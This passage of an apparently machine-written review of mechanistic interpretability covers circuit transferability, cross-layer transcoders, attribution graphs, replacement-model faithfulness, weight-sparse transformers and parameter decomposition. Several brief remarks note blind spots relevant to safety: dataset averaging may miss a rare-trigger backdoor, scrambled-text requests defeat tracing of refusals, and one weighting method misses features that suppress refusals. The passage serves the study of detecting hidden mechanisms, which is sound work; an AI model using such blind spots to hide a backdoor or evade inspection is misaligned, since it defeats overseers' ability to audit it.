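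They also tested this without using the circuits. In the four larger models, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. The model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Whole circuits were not quite interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the common-word circuits' edges. When they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, the edges again carried over well between frequency bands, but the difference between the two directions was reversed in four of the five models.

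A negative result like this is convincing only if the method could have found a real difference. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair. Six of them learned both rules and used separate parts for them. Disabling the later attention heads impaired only copying, and disabling the later MLP layers impaired only recall.

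The method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. This makes it less likely that the method missed specialisation in the Pythia models. But the two rules were deliberately very different, so the control doesn't show that the method could detect a subtle difference. The method also treats a component as the same regardless of which features it uses or which position it acts on.

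### Keeping edges or keeping components

The way many researchers test circuits would have hidden these differences. An edge-level test keeps only the connections the search selected, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection.

A source-level test can run a much larger circuit than the one the researcher describes. An attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the queries, keys and values of later heads, 12 to MLP layers and one to the output. If a circuit includes just one of these edges, the test keeps all 409.

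Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges common to all five conditions. In the largest Pythia model, these edges gave the right answer 12% of the time in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The source-level test alone would have hidden how poorly the shared edges performed in the largest model. Such a test can support a claim that certain components matter, but not a claim about how they connect.

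### Other versions of the same task

Changing how common the words are doesn't change the structure of a prompt. Rai and colleagues made larger changes in four tasks, such as adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences, putting a sentence in the passive voice or replacing names with letters. For each version, they found a circuit made up of 5% of the model's edges and tested it on other versions of the same task.

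They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models, the largest with eight billion parameters. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version about as well as that version's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. They counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some of the failures may be small.

Others were large. In one task, the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, and the model has to answer a question about what is in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for positions further apart overlapped less and transferred less well.

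A failure in one direction may only mean that one version needs everything the other needs, plus something extra. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total. Their circuits had a median overlap of 45%, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap would have been a poor guide to which circuits were interchangeable.

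Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group, to avoid merging different mechanisms. This largely separated the two versions in all seven of the clearest cases. On the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

A circuit can also carry over to new inputs merely because it provides a nearly constant signal that the model needs. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that matter when a small model answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and by nearly as much on ten new questions. But replacing their activity on a question with their activity on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons provide a signal that the model needs on these questions,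 but there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular city.

Yavuz then studied two-step questions, such as a riddle that requires the model to think of Simba before it can answer Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Patching 12 neurons with their activity on a question about Simba usually made the model answer with the intermediate step, in this case Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Across three models, in 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. These groups still worked when Yavuz rephrased the question, but had much less effect on other riddles.

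Li and Subramani (2026) report in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a circuit's consistency between examples of a task depends on the size of its units. Circuits made of whole components are consistent, but they aren't specific to the task because they consist largely of the same MLP layers whatever the task. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to the task but vary between examples.

### Whether the algorithm is enough

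One reply is that researchers want to know the algorithm, and different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Two compilers can turn one program into different machine code, and someone reconstructing the program needn't care which compiler produced the code.

The copying experiment supports this reply. The edges common to all five conditions contain between 85% and 100% of the two-step copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads supply information to induction heads. In the largest model, these edges involve all 25 heads that have the attention pattern expected of induction heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues, who followed Pythia models through training and found that the algorithm for the indirect-object task stayed the same while the components performing it changed. Gao and Gao's account of in-context learning likewise describes the same roles in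 three models.

The XOR network is a counterexample, because its algorithm was ambiguous too. The two candidate algorithms always give the same output, and both passed the causal test. Training on more gates reduced the number of explanations, so this kind of ambiguity might be rarer in a language model that has to share its components among thousands of tasks, but nobody can list every explanation of a language model to check.

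Not every task has a single algorithm, either. Rai and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics and retrieve items from a list with three interacting mechanisms. A component can also keep the same role but work differently on different inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a finding by Franco and colleagues that the same name mover head uses different internal signals for different sentence templates.

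Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter, as long as an explanation predicts the model's behaviour or allows someone to control it. That seems right for understanding and for many predictions. Someone who knows that a model copies whatever followed the earlier occurrence of a word can predict its answer without knowing which edges carry the information. But they can't predict from this alone what will happen when an engineer disables a particular head, because that depends on what other routes the information can take.

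The reply helps even less with ruling out hidden mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search several times and keeping only the edges that most runs select. This is a sensible way to find the usual mechanism, but it discards any edge that appears in only one run. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging over a dataset may recover only part of a mechanism that few of the examples use. A backdoor that responds to a rare trigger would be such a mechanism.

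## Replacement models and attribution graphs

Explaining a single prompt at a time can catch mechanisms that are active on only a few prompts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features as units instead of attention heads and whole MLP layers. They built a replacement model, in which separately trained features replace the MLP layers. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how those features led to one output.

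MLP layers had made this kind of tracing difficult. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, so the effect of one feature on the next depends on what else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider layer that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, with only a few features active at once. Researchers can then trace connections from one transcoder feature to another without going through the neurons.

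### Training the replacement

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. Let *x*_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and *y*_ℓ the real output of the MLP there. An encoder *E*_ℓ calculates the activity of the features at that layer:

*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*E*_ℓ *x*_ℓ)

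JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Decoders *D*_kℓ then turn the features of layer ℓ and all earlier layers into a reconstruction of the MLP's output:

*ŷ*_ℓ = Σₖ *D*_kℓ *a*_k, for *k* from 1 to ℓ

Training minimises this loss:

Σ_ℓ ‖*ŷ*_ℓ − *y*_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(*c* ‖*d*_ℓi‖ *a*_ℓi)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity. Here *a*_ℓi is the activity of feature *i* at layer ℓ, and ‖*d*_ℓi‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second term roughly counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

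The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on average, and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with five million features for Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, would take about 3,844 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

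When they swapped the largest CLT into the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial predictions. The choice of prompts can affect this figure a lot. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the prompts used in that study.

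Small percentage errors can also mean a large loss of ability. Bushnaq estimates that inserting a sparse autoencoder at a single layer usually makes a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Papers often report how much of the loss increase from deleting the layer's activity is avoided by using the autoencoder instead. If deletion raises the loss from 2 to 13 and the autoencoder raises it to 3, the score is 91%, even though a rise from 2 to 3 is severe. Bushnaq's estimate is for autoencoders, not CLTs, but replacing every MLP layer at once gives errors more chances to build up.

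### Correcting the replacement for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. They run the original model on the prompt, then freeze the replacement model's attention patterns and the denominators that normalise its residual stream at the values from that run. At every layer and token position, they also add the difference between the original MLP's output and the CLT's reconstruction.

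The result is a local replacement model, whose output on this prompt is identical to the original model's. The match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the correction would produce it however poor the CLT was. The local replacement model's advantage is that the influences on each feature now add up, and the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active.

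### Tracing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model could not have memorised the acronym.

The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. It also has error nodes, which stand for the corrections added back at each layer and position. An edge from a feature *s* to a later feature *t* has the strength

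*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*_s Σ_ℓ *d*_sℓᵀ *J*_ℓ *e*_t

Here *a*_s is the activity of *s*, *d*_sℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and *e*_t is the vector *t* uses to read the residual stream. *J*_ℓ combines every route from that write to *t*'s input through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the layer of *s* to the layer before *t*. If *s* has an activity of 4 and the rest of the expression comes to 0.5, the edge contributes 2. The edges into *t* add up to its total input, which determines whether it is active.

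In the acronym graph, the main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features on each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right position. Features on "Digital" promote "say D" as the first of the remaining letters, and features on "Analytics" promote "say A" as the second. These two "say" features contribute to "say DA", which feeds into "say DAG". Other features represent that the model is writing an acronym and that the N is already there.

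Ameisen and colleagues worked out these labels by hand and grouped features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for this prompt. They tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none worked well enough.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strength of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If *A* is the resulting table of edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

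*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

By default, pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Two scores measure what a graph captures. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. It is unrelated to the completeness that Wang and colleagues tested. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at an error node.

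For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors compound across steps. If a token affects a feature, the feature affects the output, and errors supply 20% of the input at each step, the completeness score is 0.80, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence on the output traces back to the token.

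A separate transcoder for each layer gave a similar completeness score on this prompt, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Part of the advantage of CLTs is their shorter paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. One path in the per-layer graph consisted of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer.

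Pruning has a cost, which the next table gives for another fictional acronym. The scores count every removed node as an error.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues publish even smaller diagrams, because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain.

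### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it provides hypotheses about the original model. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activity, write the result into the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The acronym experiment suppressed each supernode by reversing the sign of its activity. Suppressing a word's features also suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA". Suppressing the feature for saying A in second place had only a minor effect on the output at this strength, but a clear effect at five times that strength.

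They ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the sum 36 + 59. The graph had one set of paths for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. The last-digit paths included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

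These tests are less demanding than they might seem. The researchers hold attention fixed, choose the range of layers where the effect is largest, and often have to push a feature well below zero to change the output. The direct effect of one feature on another is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, because the intervention uses the same vectors and frozen attention used to compute the edge. The tests mainly check whether the effect continues through later features as predicted.

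As a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. The graph's estimates of influence had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with these changes, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly. The graph is a fairly good guide to which features most influence one another, but the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and the agreement on direct effects is partly guaranteed by construction.

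They also made the same changes in the original and the local replacement model and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over the following layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct the model's activity more accurately.

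### Why the model attends where it does

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why it moves. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to features on the tokens of option B, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Elhage and colleagues could explain more than that in a toy model in 2021.

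Kamath and colleagues addressed this in July 2025 with QK attributions, the method behind their account of the Aunt Sally prompt. Once sparse autoencoders express the residual stream as a sum of features, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ *v*ᵢᵀ *W*_QK *v*ⱼ + terms for biases and errors

Here *a*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the activity and vector of a feature on the query side, and *a*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are those of a feature on the key side. The pairs of features with the largest terms are the ones that make the head attend.

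A researcher also needs to know which attention heads carry a given edge of the graph. This is hard with transcoders, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore used autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and can pass through only one head at a time. But effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for inputs very close to the one studied. They had tried two other methods that keep the transcoder approach, but these built up larger errors, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

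In the World War II example, the heads responsible for the answer attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. They always do so to some extent, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to A or C.

QK attributions also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another group does so if they don't. The model doesn't seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, where they respond to features for numbers five apart.

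The repair is only partial, because error nodes still obscure how the "correct answer" features arise. The method also explains a head's score for one position at a time, but positions compete for attention, so a head may attend to B because something lowered its score for A. The data include the negative terms, but a researcher has to find the important ones by hand.

### Error nodes, inactive features and feature splitting

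An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware written in scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refuses, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so they cannot trace what caused the refusal. They find this unsurprising, because a CLT is likely to do badly on text unlike its training data. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, since attackers deliberately write such text. A different replacement may reduce the errors. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that mixtures of linear transforms reconstructed a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku significantly better than transcoders with the same number of active units.

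The graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity may explain the model's behavior. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and questions suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone, a researcher has to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the suppressed features aren't in the graph by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by pairing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name, and looking at features active in at least one prompt from each pair. This works when a researcher already suspects what is missing. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

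Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A real "say *during*" feature would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features became more specific as the CLT grew, but a smaller CLT would reproduce less of the model. Grouping narrow features by hand helps with a single prompt, but a different subset of the group may be active on the next prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether the two prompts use the same mechanism.

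Mislabeled features are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features exactly, because they could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. In one case, they had labeled a feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They expect the problem to be much worse for features related to refusal, which nobody can check this way.

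### From one prompt to every prompt

A graph covers one prompt, but the CLT's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle researchers could use them to work out how every feature affects every other on any input. The direct connection from feature *i* to feature *j* is a fixed number *V*ᵢⱼ, which measures how well the vectors that *i* writes match the vector that *j* reads.

Most of these connections are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active on the same token.

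They tried to filter out such interference by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its features are active together:

*V*ᵢⱼ × 𝔼[*a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ] / 𝔼[*a*ⱼ]

This left many more connections that made sense. But if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a weight of zero. The method would therefore miss a feature that reliably suppresses a warning or a refusal.

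### Later versions and replications

Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode say that these versions reproduced many of the original findings, though usually on smaller models with less interesting behaviour. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that handles models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can also trace graphs through ordinary neurons.

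*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are similar to Anthropic's scores or better. Its CLTs explain 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The two sets of scores come from different models and prompts, so they don't show that the method has improved. According to Lindsey and colleagues, CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders even with the same number of parameters, but in many cases error nodes still prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

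The joint report also found that a replacement model that imitates the original more closely doesn't always give a better graph. Researchers trained the transcoders for GPT-2 further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

A behaviour already explained by hand makes a more informative test. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the task of completing a date with a larger number. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already identified neurons in GPT-2 small that favour later years in this task. The CLT had 589,824 features, and its replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 small 59% of the time. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the graph led to features that are active just before larger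 numbers in ordinary text, without the experiments that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had needed.

But the results were less clean than the earlier ones. Some influential features promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, and one affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11. Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might filter out some of these features.

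Results with image models have been mixed too. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy when CLTs replaced only the late layers, but got worse when they replaced all the layers. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that when transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator, the new pictures kept the composition and object placement but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

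### Whether the replacement works the same way

Even a perfect reconstruction could come from a different mechanism than the original model's. The replacement model shares the original's mechanism to the extent that it responds to interventions in the same way, a property Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple case in which a transcoder computes its outputs differently from the network it replaces. The original network replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, using two neurons per number: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same solution. But when one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature for that list alone, although the original network treats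 it like any other. Training penalises active features, and memorising the list let the transcoder use one feature instead of three.

Training the transcoder to match how the original's output responds to small changes in the input removed the memorised feature, though some of the other features were slightly off. Olah presents this result as preliminary. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, because superposition affects how the output responds.

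CLTs have a further incentive to depart from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a hand-built network with two MLP layers and four inputs. The first layer checks whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and the second checks whether both are true. A CLT reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 possible inputs using eight features, all in the first layer, that formed a lookup table from inputs to answers. Anyone reading the CLT would conclude that the network takes one step, but the network can't compute the answer without the neuron in its second layer.

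The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The concatenated vector has length √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one of these vectors have a total length of 4. Ignoring the tanh, the penalty for one early feature that writes to all four layers is half the penalty for a chain of features that follows the real steps.

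Language models show signs of the same thing. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders spread theirs evenly. The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations for the same output. Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has memorised the MIT software licence and correctly continues one of its lists of verbs with "sell". According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the CLT graph looks like pure memorisation, but the per-layer graph also includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features made the model output "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented.

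This makes it likely that the general features are real and that the CLT missed them. The researchers concede that they can't be certain, because nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma. They suggest penalising the decoder vectors for each layer separately, which would remove the discount. A commenter who had tried this on another model saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

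Per-layer transcoders carry the same risk, since Olah's example involves a single layer. Both kinds of transcoder can also break up structure that spans many features. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show only lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits, not the helix.

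Part of the reason is that a single feature can't represent a sum in one step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is a quantity that depends on the first number plus one that depends on the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature active on both sums that equal 5 must also be active on at least one that doesn't, so the CLT needs intermediate features that are each active on a few combinations. Such features can produce the right answer to every sum while revealing little about how the model represents numbers.

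## Changing the units of explanation

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. They usually blamed superposition, in which a network packs many concepts into too few neurons, so the concepts have to be separated before anyone can look for circuits. But circuits might also be hard to interpret because researchers chose the wrong units, or studied the right ones with poor tools. Since 2025, different teams have tried training networks that are less able to mix concepts together, decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations, and returning to single neurons.

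A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things, even if the network doesn't use superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature's direction lies at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features are at right angles to each other and don't interfere. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point in general terms and adds that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

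There is better evidence that tangling is possible. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons learned to imitate a sparse one with 8,192, with a normalised squared error of only 0.078. A dense layer can therefore closely approximate a sparse one eight times as wide, as the superposition hypothesis assumes, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such layers.

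### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. Neurons in these models have only a few connections, so they can't read from every coordinate, or channel, of the residual stream, as neurons in an ordinary transformer can. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

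Making the activity sparse would not be enough, because even a perfect set of features would have misleading connections through the shared residual stream, according to an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Setting the weights themselves to zero removes those connections directly.

After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. Training starts with a dense model and usually reaches the target sparsity halfway through. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survives. The program also allows only about a quarter of the activations at each location to be nonzero.

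Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To isolate a circuit, they learned a mask over individual neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of the residual stream. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over the whole training text. This is stricter than the method Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit, which averaged over similar prompts. Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%.

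The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. The last position therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head uses a high average to detect nesting. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat, and few circuit explanations have predicted a failure this specific.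 Gao and colleagues confirmed that the whole model makes this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability.

Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, the first author, also compares them with the indirect-object circuit. His team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, while that circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each. He concedes that the comparison is not straightforward, because his team built models to be interpretable and Wang and colleagues studied an existing one.

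### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider improves the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

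Some of the circuits would also be hard to find without knowing the task in advance. The four main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough to check one by one. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and 59 less important parts add another 1,217. This difficulty matters more for safety than the size of the finished circuit, because a search for unknown dangerous mechanisms can't start from a list of tasks.

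*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But Gao warns that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits his team selected.

A small, readable circuit can also be wrong. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their ablation test was imperfect and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

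To apply the method to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two before each attention and MLP layer. Training included forward passes that started in one model and finished in the other, and rewarded these mixed passes for matching the dense model's predictions.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a small dense model with four layers, paired with two sparse models of the same depth. In the first sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second sparse model, they made a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", and the translated change had a weaker effect on the dense model. These results suggest that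 the sparse and dense models represent the same information, but they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. To save computation, they propose training a bridged model only on important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition explains an existing model by splitting its weights into simple pieces. A transcoder approximates an MLP layer with a different kind of function, which makes its features hard to relate to the layer's original weights. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem because its pieces are parts of those weights, and researchers can use it to split attention layers in the same way as MLP layers.

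*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, who all worked at the AI company Goodfire, developed a more robust method that needed less computation, and tested it on slightly larger models. With five colleagues, they then decomposed a full language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

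The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces:

*W* ≈ Σ_c *u*_c *v*_cᵀ

Each piece measures the incoming activity *x* along one direction, *v*_c, and writes the result along another, *u*_c. If the activity along *v*_c is 3, the piece adds 3*u*_c to the matrix's output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share neurons.

A second network estimates the importance *g*_c of each piece at each token, from 0 (dispensable) to 1 (necessary). To check these estimates, the training program multiplies every piece by a number between *g*_c and 1 and measures how far the model's predictions move. A necessary piece always stays whole, while a dispensable one may be partly or completely removed. The training objective is

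*L* = β₁*L*_adv + β₂*L*_rand + β₃*L*_imp + β₄*L*_freq + β₅*L*_rest

where the β's are weights for the five terms. *L*_rand is the KL divergence from the original predictions when the program picks the multipliers at random, and *L*_adv is the divergence when it searches for the most damaging ones. *L*_imp penalises importance, so that each token needs few pieces. *L*_freq discourages pieces that are important on many tokens, because some pieces had combined two unrelated jobs. *L*_rest penalises whatever part of the original weights the pieces fail to reproduce.

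The random and adversarial terms test combinations of removals because two pieces can cancel each other out. Removing both then leaves the output unchanged, so a lenient method would classify both as dispensable. With these terms, both count as important because removing only one would change the output.

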